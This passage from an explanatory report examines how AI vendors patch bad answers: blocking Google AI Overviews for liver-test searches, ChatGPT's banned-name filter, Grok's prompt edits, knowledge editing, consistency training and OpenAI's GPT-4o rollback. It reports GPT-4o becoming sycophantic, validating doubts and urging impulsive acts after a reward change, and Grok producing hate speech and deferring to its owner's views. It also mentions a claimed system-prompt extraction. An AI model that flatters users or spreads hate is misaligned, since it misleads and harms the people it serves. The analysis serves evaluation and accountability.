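Publicity can change the answer too. Engadget found that a search for "disregard" could now bring up articles about the bug. Islam Channel reports that the overview about being alone with a Muslim later described the situation as completely normal and mentioned the controversy. Google may have repaired its system, but the news coverage had also filled what was probably a data void with pages about that exact search. A similar search that journalists hadn't written about would be a better test of whether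 Google fixed the problem.

A proper measurement would separate the trigger from the answer. For a given wording,

P(bad answer) = P(overview appears) × P(bad answer | overview appears).

If 10 per cent of overviews on a subject were bad regardless of how people phrased the search, and overviews appeared as often as they did in the Washington University audit, 6.5 per cent of questions would lead to a bad answer, compared with about 1 per cent of other searches. The model would be equally unreliable in both cases. A vendor can also reduce the rate of bad answers to zero by withholding the overview, as Google did for "disregard", without improving the model.

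A tester therefore needs to record, for every run, whether an overview appeared, which pages it cited and what it said. For the August case, the tester would also need to use the same sentence for every group and choose the groups in advance. If the warnings changed with the group named while the cited pages stayed the same, retrieval would be an unlikely cause. Xu and colleagues have released their code, which collects the overview, its citations and the ordinary results for each search, so other researchers could adapt it for this test.

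## Blocking the answer to particular questions

Withholding an AI answer, as Google did for "disregard", is often the fastest patch, because the vendor can do it before anyone knows what went wrong. The vendor has to balance how many bad answers the block stops against how many good ones it withholds.

### Three ways to withhold an answer

The narrowest method is to match exact queries. The software compares each query with a list and shows no AI answer if it finds a match. It would usually ignore capitals and punctuation, so "What is the normal range for liver blood tests?" would match the same words without the question mark. "Normal liver blood test range" would still get an AI answer. Engineers can broaden the rule, for example by blocking AI answers to any query that contains both "liver" and "range", but that would also block one for "price range for chicken liver".

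A vendor can instead train a classifier to recognise a subject, and withhold the answer to any query that scores above a chosen threshold. In an invented example, a classifier for questions about liver test results scores "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) at 0.93, "how long do liver test results take" at 0.71 and "liver and onions recipe" at 0.02. With a threshold of 0.8, the system withholds only the answer about the reference range. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch more unusual wordings of that question, but would also withhold a harmless answer about waiting times. Vendors have blocked whole subjects, such as elections.

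Both of these methods check the question, whereas an output filter checks the draft answer. The simplest output filters look for words on a list. This works better for names than for claims, because there are only a few ways to write a person's name.

### The names ChatGPT could not say

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the assistant could not say "David Mayer". According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT wrote "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat when the reporter typed that name, or the name of either of the law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, anywhere in a conversation. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

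Two details suggest that OpenAI was filtering ChatGPT's output. The error also occurred when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That prompt doesn't contain the name, so a filter on the question would have missed it unless OpenAI had also listed the backward spelling. According to Neowin's *OpenAI finally reveals why ChatGPT won't say "David Mayer"*, the chatbot also sometimes froze mid-sentence, as it would if a filter checked the text as the model wrote it. OpenAI may have checked the questions as well.

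The filter was part of the consumer product, not the model. Willison (2024) noted that the API was unaffected, so a researcher who tested the same names there would have found nothing wrong.

Several of the people had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 over false statements about him. Turley wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had publicly explained how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data. But Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reports that Zittrain had made no such complaint and had no idea why he was on the list.

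That article accuses the Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards of presenting speculation about the cause as fact. Edwards replied in the comments that the names were in a hard-coded filter that dated from April 2023, after a settlement with Hood. He added that OpenAI had not disputed his reporting, though a company's silence is weak confirmation. OpenAI did say that an internal tool had flagged the name David Mayer by mistake. This confirms that it had a tool for flagging names, but doesn't explain the other five names.

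The block shows that an output filter can have excellent coverage and still be a poor patch. It presumably stopped almost every false statement about Turley in the ChatGPT app, but also every true one. It also applied to every David Mayer. Users guessed that the name referred to an heir of the Rothschild banking family, and conspiracy theories spread. Techdirt thought a theatre historian was more likely. Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, reported on 3 December that ChatGPT could say "David Mayer" again but still failed on the other names.

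OpenAI has since developed a way to block specific personal details about a public figure while still giving users other relevant public information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, a summary of an investigation into ChatGPT. A list of names couldn't do this, because the system has to recognise the detail as well as the person.

### Normal ranges for liver tests

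Patients who receive the results of a liver function test, which is a group of blood tests, may well search for the normal values. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says that in early 2025 it noticed a problem with Google's answers to such searches. The case became widely known when the Guardian investigated Google's AI Overviews about health. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the newspaper's findings to 2 January 2026.

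The Guardian found that the overview for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" was full of numbers that took no account of the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people might wrongly conclude that their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment. The newspaper also found an overview that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend. Another listed the pap test, a test for cervical cancer, as a test for vaginal cancer. The head of a cancer charity told the newspaper that this was "completely wrong information", as Search Engine Journal reports.

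On Sunday 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google no longer showed an overview for that question or for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". But according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, overviews still appeared for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range". Google said it was reviewing these new examples.

iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* reports that the variants no longer produced an overview when searched several hours after the Guardian's article. In some cases the top result was the Guardian's article about the removal. Google still offered to run the query in AI Mode. Hindustan Times' *Google quietly pulls AI summaries for select medical search queries* gives the same account and points out that people could therefore still get an AI-written medical answer.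 Neither article describes AI Mode's answers, so they may or may not have repeated the bare list of numbers.

Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that the two original questions still had no overview on Tuesday morning. Searchers saw short excerpts from ordinary search results instead.

Google didn't confirm that it had removed anything. A spokesperson told The Independent that the company does not comment on individual removals, but works on "broad improvements" when overviews miss some context and also acts under its policies where appropriate. Google's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The company told Gizmodo that the vast majority of its overviews provide accurate information.

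In the clinicians' finding, "many instances" could mean fewer than half, although Hindustan Times paraphrases it as most of the content. The examples also covered several conditions, so the statement doesn't show whether the clinicians thought the liver ranges were right. Even a range that is correct for some patients can mislead others if the overview doesn't specify which patients it applies to.

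The charity welcomed the removal but thought it too limited. Its director of communications, Vanessa Hebditch, told the Guardian that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading overview. She described the focus on one search result as "nit-picking", because Google could turn off that overview without dealing with the wider problem of AI answers about health. She also objected that the overviews included no warning that people with normal liver test results can still have serious liver disease.

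On 29 January, the British Liver Trust (2026) repeated the concern about rewording. Together with other health organisations, it asked search companies to direct people to National Health Service advice, give priority to verified British sources, and state clearly that AI text can't replace medical advice. Blocking an overview removes the false reassurance but does none of these things, so the searcher gets the missing warning only if one of the remaining pages provides it.

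### Google's 2024 repairs

The removal seems to conflict with Google's 2024 statement that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but works on updates that also help with queries it hasn't seen before.

Google's changes to its trigger that year work more like a subject classifier than a list of queries. Besides the restrictions on nonsensical queries, they included further "triggering refinements" for health. Google also aimed to show no overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly.

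Google also removes individual overviews that break its content policies, such as those that are potentially harmful or obscene. It said in 2024 that it had found such violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. At that rate, 7 billion such queries would produce fewer than 1,000 violations, which is few enough to remove individually. The figure covers only the policy violations that Google found, not all errors. An overview that gives a correct range but leaves out an important warning might not count as a violation.

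Google could therefore have removed the liver overviews under its policies without contradicting its 2024 statement. In its 2026 reply, Google mentioned both broad improvements and action under its policies, but didn't say which applied here. It would have contradicted the statement if it only added two wordings to a list, but not if it removed two answers quickly while preparing a broader change.

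The liver case shows that the 2024 health refinements were not enough for these searches. Xu and colleagues also found in their audit that overviews still appeared for health searches in general.

### Inferring the method from outside

Google doesn't publish its rules for when an overview appears, so outsiders have to infer how it blocks one from the searches affected. The table shows what they would expect after each kind of block.

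| Search tried after the patch | Exact match | Subject classifier | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported wording | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| A new wording of the same question | Answered | Usually withheld | Withheld if the answer contains the listed text |
| A harmless question on the same subject | Answered | Sometimes withheld | Usually answered |
| A different question that leads to the same bad statement | Answered | Depends on the subject | Withheld if the answer contains the listed text |

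The Guardian's first results fit exact matching, because the reported questions lost their overviews while the reworded versions kept them. The usual pattern of Google's overviews makes a targeted change even more likely. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 60.6 per cent of searches beginning with "what" produced an overview, compared with 12.6 per cent of three-word searches that weren't questions. In the liver case, the full questions had no overview and the three-word search had one. An ordinary change to what triggers overviews would be unlikely to reverse the pattern. The comparison is rough because half of the audit's searches were about sport. Reporters may also have tried other variants that produced no overview and not mentioned them.

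Android Authority states as fact that Google removed overviews only for specific flagged phrases. The evidence also fits a classifier with a high threshold that missed the abbreviation "LFT", a broader update that had not yet reached every server, or possibly an output filter that blocks particular text. Such a filter might have let the overview for "lft reference range" through if that overview presented the numbers differently.

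When the variants disappeared a few hours later, Google may have added two more entries to a list, or it may have finished a broader repair. A national newspaper had published the variants by then, so a better test would use unpublished wordings, such as "are my liver bloods normal", and harmless questions about how long results take or whether to fast beforehand. If the unpublished wordings still produced the list of numbers, Google had probably blocked individual queries. If the harmless questions had also lost their overviews, it more likely blocked the whole subject.

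The tester would need to have run these searches before the patch too. About three quarters of the 278 health searches in the audit had no overview, so a missing overview isn't evidence of a block unless one used to appear for that search. Running each search several times would also help rule out ordinary variation.

If Google had retrained a model that both the overview and AI Mode use, or removed a misleading page from its index, AI Mode's answers should have changed too. If AI Mode still gave the same list of numbers, the block probably affected only the overview. This test isn't conclusive either, because the two features may use different models.

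### Coverage against over-blocking

If 1,000 searches a day produce the same bad answer and 400 of them use one of two known wordings, blocking those wordings covers 40 per cent of the searches. The other 600 still produce the bad answer.

The vendor could use a classifier instead. It stops 900 of the 1,000 bad answers, a coverage of 90 per cent, but it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 50,000 harmless searches made each day on related subjects, so it withholds 1,000 good answers. Even with an error rate of only 2 per cent, 53 per cent of the 1,900 answers it withholds are acceptable.

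The vendor can also raise the classifier's threshold. Suppose the classifier then stops 700 bad answers and wrongly flags only 0.2 per cent of the harmless searches.

| Patch | Bad answers stopped | Coverage | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on two wordings | 400 | 40% | 0 |
| Classifier with a high threshold | 700 | 70% | 100 |
| Classifier with a low threshold | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |

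Which patch is best depends on how harmful a bad answer is and how useful a good one is. Let *h* be the average harm of a bad answer and *v* the average value of a good one, measured on the same scale. Compared with exact matching, the low-threshold classifier stops another 500 bad answers and loses 1,000 good ones. It is better if

500*h* > 1,000*v*, or *h* > 2*v*.

So the classifier is worth using if one bad answer does more harm than two good answers do good. But the vendor should also compare the two thresholds. Moving from exact matching to the high threshold stops 300 more bad answers and loses 100 good ones, which is worthwhile if *h* is more than a third of *v*. Moving from the high threshold to the low one stops only 200 more bad answers and loses another 900 good ones, which is worthwhile only if *h* is more than 4.5 times *v*. A vendor that thinks a bad answer does three times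 as much harm as a good answer does good should therefore choose the high threshold, even though the low one also beats exact matching.

For liver tests, the harm could easily be that large. Someone who skips a follow-up appointment may lose the chance of early treatment, whereas people who get no overview about test waiting times still have a page of links. Losing an answer usually does more harm in a chatbot, which may offer no links, and it did even more when ChatGPT ended the whole conversation.

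The zero in the table assumes that the two blocked wordings always produce the bad answer. Answers vary between runs, so these wordings may sometimes produce a good answer, which the block also withholds. If a quarter of their answers were good, the block would withhold about 133 good answers along with the 400 bad ones.

Coverage also depends on whether the tester counts wordings or searches. If the 1,000 searches used 100 different wordings, the list would cover 2 per cent of the wordings but 40 per cent of the searches. Outsiders can usually count only wordings, because Google doesn't publish how often people type each one. A researcher who tried 100 variants of the liver question once each could therefore find very low coverage even if the patch protected most searchers. Testing only the wordings from the news would wrongly suggest a coverage of 100 per cent.

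### The case for narrow removal

A vendor can add a query to a list within minutes, knows exactly which searches the change will affect, and can easily undo it. A classifier needs examples and testing, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

Blocking answers only to particular questions leaves other useful answers in place. If Google's clinicians were right that many of the criticised overviews were accurate, blocking all overviews about liver disease, or about health, would have withheld a lot of sound information. Google gave a similar reason for keeping its overviews about cancer and mental health, saying that these linked to well-known and reputable sources (Mathur, 2026, *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*).

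That reason is weaker than it looks, because a link to a good website doesn't guarantee a good summary of it. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources is largely independent of how accurately the overview represents them. However, they measured source quality using ratings of news sites, which may not work as well for medical sites.

A narrow block takes minutes to apply, but it doesn't help patients until the vendor decides to act. The British Liver Trust noticed the problem in early 2025, and Google removed the overviews about a year later, after a national newspaper had written about them. The remaining gaps may also affect the people most at risk. A patient holding a test report might copy the abbreviation "LFT" from it, and Google still showed an overview for that wording.

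A vendor can look for such gaps itself. A charity can only guess at wordings and type them in one at a time, but Google could run the liver searches from its own logs through its system and look for other wordings that produce the same list of numbers. It could then block the answers to those too, without withholding answers to unrelated questions about the liver.

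## Changing the instructions or retraining the model

Withholding an answer hides a mistake that the system can still make. To get a correct answer instead, a vendor can edit the system prompt, overwrite a fact stored in the model, train the model further or switch to another version. Each of these fixes can also change answers that nobody complained about.

Letter counting shows how a repair can look complete when it isn't. Chatbots became known for saying that "strawberry" has two r's. People later asked about "blueberry", and some got the answer "three b's". A model receives tokens instead of letters, so "strawberry" might reach it as "straw" and "berry". Unless it spells the word out, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

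Suppose a repair only teaches a model to say "three" whenever someone asks about letters in the name of a berry.

| Question | Correct answer | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| How many r's are there in "strawberry"? | 3 | 3 |
| How often does r appear in "strawberry"? | 3 | 3 |
| How many r's are there in "raspberry"? | 3 | 3 |
| How many r's are there in "blueberry"? | 2 | 3 |
| How many b's are there in "blueberry"? | 2 | 3 |
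| How many r's are there in the misspelling "strawbery"? | 2 | 3 |

A tester who stopped after "raspberry" would think the model had learned to count, because "raspberry" has three r's, the same number as "strawberry". A good test also includes questions that the repair was not built for and that have a different correct answer. But a wrong answer about "blueberry" doesn't prove that the vendor patched one word, because a model that had read many web pages about the three r's in "strawberry" could make the same mistake.

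### Editing the system prompt

Editing the system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update, as Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025). But a sentence written into the prompt to fix one problem can affect answers on any subject.

On 8 July 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to other software that had added outdated instructions to Grok's input, and said the underlying language model was not the cause. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

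To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI found that Grok had prioritized these instructions over its core values and reinforced hate speech from earlier posts in the same thread. Matching the tone of a thread about gardening is harmless, so a test on ordinary posts could easily have missed the problem.

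xAI said that it normally tests a new model by itself and then again as part of Grok on X, including how the system prompt works with different kinds of users. It did not say whether the July update had gone through these tests. After the failure, it deleted the old instructions, simulated the posts and threads that had led to the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. The simulations could show that the known failures were gone. Like a retest of "strawberry", they couldn't show how Grok would respond to threads that nobody had reported.

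The outdated instructions may not have been the only cause. PolitiFact points out that xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. In the new text, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI's statement gives the conclusions of its ablations but not the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the published changes mattered. Running the same threads with each set of instructions separately, and then with both, would show how much each contributed.

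The New York Times similarly put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using the system prompts that xAI had published at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to choose without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

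By 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Unless the reporters asked each question several times, some of the differences could be ordinary variation between repeated answers, but that would not explain why so many answers moved in the same direction.

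Soon afterwards, xAI fixed two problems in a newer model, Grok 4, by editing its prompt. When someone asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When someone asked "What do you think?", it looked up what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. It searched for Musk's opinions when asked about US immigration policy but didn't mention him when asked about the best type of mango. xAI added an instruction to stop these searches, although The Decoder notes that the prompt had not explicitly told the model to consider Musk's opinions.

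Willison (2025) records the new lines. In one, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, probably because some users could still get Grok to search by asking it to. But if Grok follows that instruction literally, it can't look up accurate news about its own recent behaviour.

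Prompt edits are also easy to reverse. The Decoder reports that on 15 July, a week after the failure, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. In May, an employee had added an unapproved warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the claim publicly until xAI disabled the instruction.

### Overwriting a stored fact

Researchers have also tried to correct a model's knowledge by changing a small part of its parameters, a technique called fact editing or knowledge editing. Neither xAI nor OpenAI mentions this technique in its account of its 2025 repairs.

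One well-known method, ROME, treats part of a layer as a memory that links keys to values. When the model reads a question about the photographer Grete Stern, its internal state provides a key, *k*. The layer multiplies *k* by a table of parameters, W, to produce a value that makes certain answers more likely. If *v* is the value that would lead to the correct answer, a simplified version of the edit is

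W′ = W + (*v* − W*k*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*),

where *k*ᵀ is *k* written as a row. The edited table now turns *k* into *v*. For another question, with key *q*, the layer's output changes by

(*v* − W*k*) × (*k* · *q*) / (*k* · *k*).

If the fraction is 0.9 for a paraphrase, the paraphrase gets 90 per cent of the change, while an unrelated question with a fraction of 0.3 gets 30 per cent, although its answer should stay the same. ROME's full formula takes other keys into account to reduce this interference. A related method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers.

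*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists three properties that researchers usually test: whether the edit works on the original question, whether it works on paraphrases, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. Newer benchmarks also test facts that follow from the edited one. In an example from *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the edit makes "Horacio Coppola" the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The paraphrase is "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" and the unrelated question is about a clock tower in London. A question that tests an implied fact could be "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?" The key for this question comes from a different name, so the edit may not affect the answer.

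In 2023, the RippleEdits benchmark tested ROME, MEMIT and a third method on implied facts. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), all three got fewer than half right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Yang and colleagues found that even the high scores on original questions, typically about 96 per cent, were misleading. Earlier tests used *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. For example, a test might supply "Horacio" and check only whether the model continues with "Coppola". Many tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any mistakes that followed.

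The team tried six editing methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had originally answered wrongly, and let the edited models write their answers normally. The average success rate was 38.5 per cent. In a larger comparison that included two other models, it was 38.9 per cent for the original questions and 35.1 per cent for paraphrases. The lenient scoring had therefore hidden a much bigger problem than paraphrasing, which was that most edits failed even on the original wording. For these figures, the team made each edit to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 successive edits to the same model, the success rate fell to about 10 per cent. A vendor who corrected facts this way as complaints came in would soon see a similar decline.

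Newer methods do better on some of the tests. *SUIT* (2025) compares three methods using 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects.

| Method | Other names for the subject | Logically implied facts | Preservation | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 13% | 19% | 7% | 22% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 21% | 100% | 60% |
| SUIT | 100% | 26% | 100% | 50% |

"Preservation" checks whether the model keeps facts that should remain true alongside the new one. AlphaEdit and SUIT passed that test every time, but failed on most logically implied facts and many other facts about the same subject. Some of these percentages may come from very few questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the same benchmark, and a comparison there on logically implied facts covered only eight or nine edits per model.

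The test for unrelated facts has problems too. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) scored Llama 3 8B before any edits. One measure gave 35.7 per cent on about half of the questions and zero on the rest, while another gave 97.6 and 81.2 per cent. A low score after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit did damage. The tester has to compare it with the score before the edit.

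Teaching a model a fact in context may help it work out the fact's implications. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that models performed clearly worse when they learned isolated facts instead of background stories, especially on questions that required applying the new knowledge.

### Training for consistent answers

A vendor can instead train the model to handle many wordings of many questions. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) defines *consistency training* as training that encourages the model to respond in the same way to the original and altered versions of a prompt, rather than directly teaching it a new behaviour.

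Sadrieh, who found in a thesis that no single wording works best for every question, also compared several ways to make models less sensitive to wording. The simplest was to write each training example in several ways and mix all the versions at random.

After each batch of training examples, the software calculates how to change every parameter to make the correct answers more likely. Sadrieh then made this calculation separately for each wording. In Llama 3.2 1B, the changes for at least two wordings went in opposite directions for 57 per cent of the parameters. Averaging the changes across wordings made the combined change about a fifth smaller than the individual ones.

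Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, replaces the average. Suppose four wordings call for changes of +0.6, +0.5, −0.4 and +0.02 to the same parameter. The average is +0.18. Prompt-TIES works in three steps:

1. For each wording, set the smallest 20 per cent of the changes to zero. Here, that removes the +0.02.
2. Add up the remaining changes to find the stronger direction. The total is +0.7, so the parameter should increase.
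3. Average only the changes in that direction. The average of +0.6 and +0.5 is +0.55.

A variant, Prompt-DARE, removes changes at random in the first step and enlarges the others to compensate.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. The average score in the table, out of 100, measures how closely the answers matched the correct ones. The variance measures how much the score for the same question changed with its wording. It would be zero if every wording scored the same, and it excludes questions that the model got wrong in every wording.

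| Model | Average score, random mixing | Average score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, random mixing | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 | 50.0 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8 | 54.1 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 64.3 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.9 | 55.0 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Prompt-TIES cut the variance of the two small models by 41 and 55 per cent, with a modest loss of accuracy. It helped the larger Llama model much less and the larger Qwen model not at all. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But both large models used LoRA and neither small one did, so model size could also explain the difference. Sadrieh also advises caution about Qwen3 8B, whose output layer was not trained.

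Prompt-TIES also needs more memory because it keeps a separate set of changes for each wording. A more consistent model isn't always more accurate. Sadrieh examined six questions on which Llama 3.2 1B had been especially inconsistent. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those answers was wrong. Such a question no longer counts toward the variance measure, so the measure can improve when a model becomes consistently wrong, which the average score helps to reveal.

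Another method in the comparison, PPCL, penalises a model when its output probabilities differ between wordings. For Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced the difference to 0.024 on new examples of the training tasks, compared with 0.032 for random mixing. On unfamiliar tasks, the difference was 0.088, slightly worse than the 0.084 for random mixing. As with "strawberry", the improvement did not carry over to questions the training wasn't designed for.

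These methods need correct answers to train on. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own majority answer instead. If more than half of the wordings of a question produce the same answer, the method trains the model to give that answer for all of them. It also moves the model's probabilities for wordings where the model is less confident towards those for wordings where it is most confident. If no answer has a majority, the method skips the question.

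Across 11 datasets, agreement between wordings rose by an average of 11.6 per cent and F1, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9 per cent. F1 improved on nine of the datasets. When the team trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 improved in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64, so the benefits were not limited to the training questions. However, if a model gives the same wrong answer to four out of five wordings, this method will teach it to get the fifth wrong too.

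Training on paraphrased questions also raised Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score from 2.186 to 2.629 in *RoParQ* (2025). That score depends on how much accuracy varies between versions of the questions, so, like the best-to-worst gap, it can miss disagreements on individual questions.

Adding web search doesn't remove the need for this kind of training. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that retrieval makes answers more factual but doesn't guarantee that reworded versions of a question get the same answer.

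Training for consistency could also go too far. *Position* (2026) argues for making models more self-consistent, but says they should ignore a user's background only when it is irrelevant to the question. Small changes in wording can also matter. A model that learns to treat similar questions alike might give the same number of days for February 2027 and February 2028. Testers should therefore combine paraphrases with questions in which one different detail changes the answer.

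### Returning to an earlier version

Further training can also create new problems. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

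The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

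An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share *w* of the reward, and quality the rest, the totals are

honest: 0.9 − 0.5*w*
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins when *w* is greater than 0.375. If *w* starts at zero and two changes each raise it by 0.2, the honest answer still wins after either change alone. Together they raise *w* to 0.4, so the training starts to favour flattery.

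Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

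The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the training. A model that had learned to please users would do well in such a trial.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published guidelines, which have a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI agrees that its guidelines discourage sycophancy, but it had no release test to check whether the model followed them.

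By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found changes that could explain the flattery. Even if the texts were genuine, the comparison would be weak evidence that the old prompt caused it, because OpenAI had edited the prompt as a stopgap. The two texts could differ even if the cause was entirely in the training.

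Returning to an earlier version is more predictable than writing a new instruction, because the vendor already knows how that version behaves in public. But it undoes the whole update, so OpenAI presumably also lost any gains from fresher data and better use of memory, and any faults the update had fixed would have come back.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat problems such as hallucination and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

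Moving to a newer version carries a similar risk. One update to Gemini reduced some kinds of harmful answers and increased others. A tester should therefore ask the old and new versions the same questions and report each type of mistake separately. If an update fixes 50 wrong answers about medicines but introduces 50 about emergency numbers, the overall accuracy won't change.

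## Testing vendors' accuracy claims from outside

A vendor can check a fix against its own logs and test questions, but the public usually sees at most a sentence about the results. To judge an assistant's accuracy, outsiders have to work out what that sentence means and then collect answers from the assistant themselves. Several teams have done this for Google's AI Overviews.

### What Google has claimed

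In its 2024 account of the early mistakes, Google wrote that its tests put the accuracy of overviews "on par" with that of featured snippets, which are passages that its software takes from web pages and displays at the top of the search results. Google didn't publish the questions it used, its definition of an accurate answer or an accuracy rate for either feature, so "on par" could mean that both are right 95 per cent of the time or that both are right 70 per cent of the time. Google also wrote that it had evaluated overviews on "samples of typical user queries", so it presumably has the figures.

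An outsider would need a fairly large test to check the claim. About 3,200 answers from each feature would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 92 per cent accuracy, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The answers should also come from the same searches. Otherwise one feature might look better only because it appears for easier questions.

Google's claims from 2026 are no more specific. It has said that overviews meet the same quality standard as its other search features, but that means little unless it also explains what the standard is and how often answers fall below it. In June, it said that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate, according to CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. That could mean 91 per cent or 99.9 per cent, and the first would mean 90 times as many wrong answers.

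### Checking one in 7 million

Google's most precise claim is its 2024 figure of fewer than one content policy violation in 7 million unique queries with an overview. The figure leaves out ordinary errors, and it depends on how thoroughly Google looked for violations. If its checks catch only one violation in ten, the true rate is ten times as high. Google also counted unique queries, so a search made by a million people counts the same as a search made by one person.

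Suppose a tester draws *n* random queries from all those with an overview and finds no violations. If the true rate were one in 7 million, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 1/7,000,000)ⁿ.

To support Google's claim with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs an *n* large enough to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. This takes about 3 × 7 million, or 21 million, queries. A single violation in the sample would raise the requirement to about 33 million.

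No outside study has collected anywhere near 21 million overviews. The crawler that Xu and colleagues used for the Washington University audit collected 7,583 in 40 days, and at that pace it would need about 300 years to collect 21 million. Outsiders also can't draw a truly random sample, because only Google has the full list of queries.

Refuting the claim would be much easier. If the true rate were one in 7 million, a random sample of 7,583 overviews would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a violation, so finding even one would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. A shocking screenshot on social media wouldn't count, because it isn't a random draw.

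### Oumi's test of short factual questions

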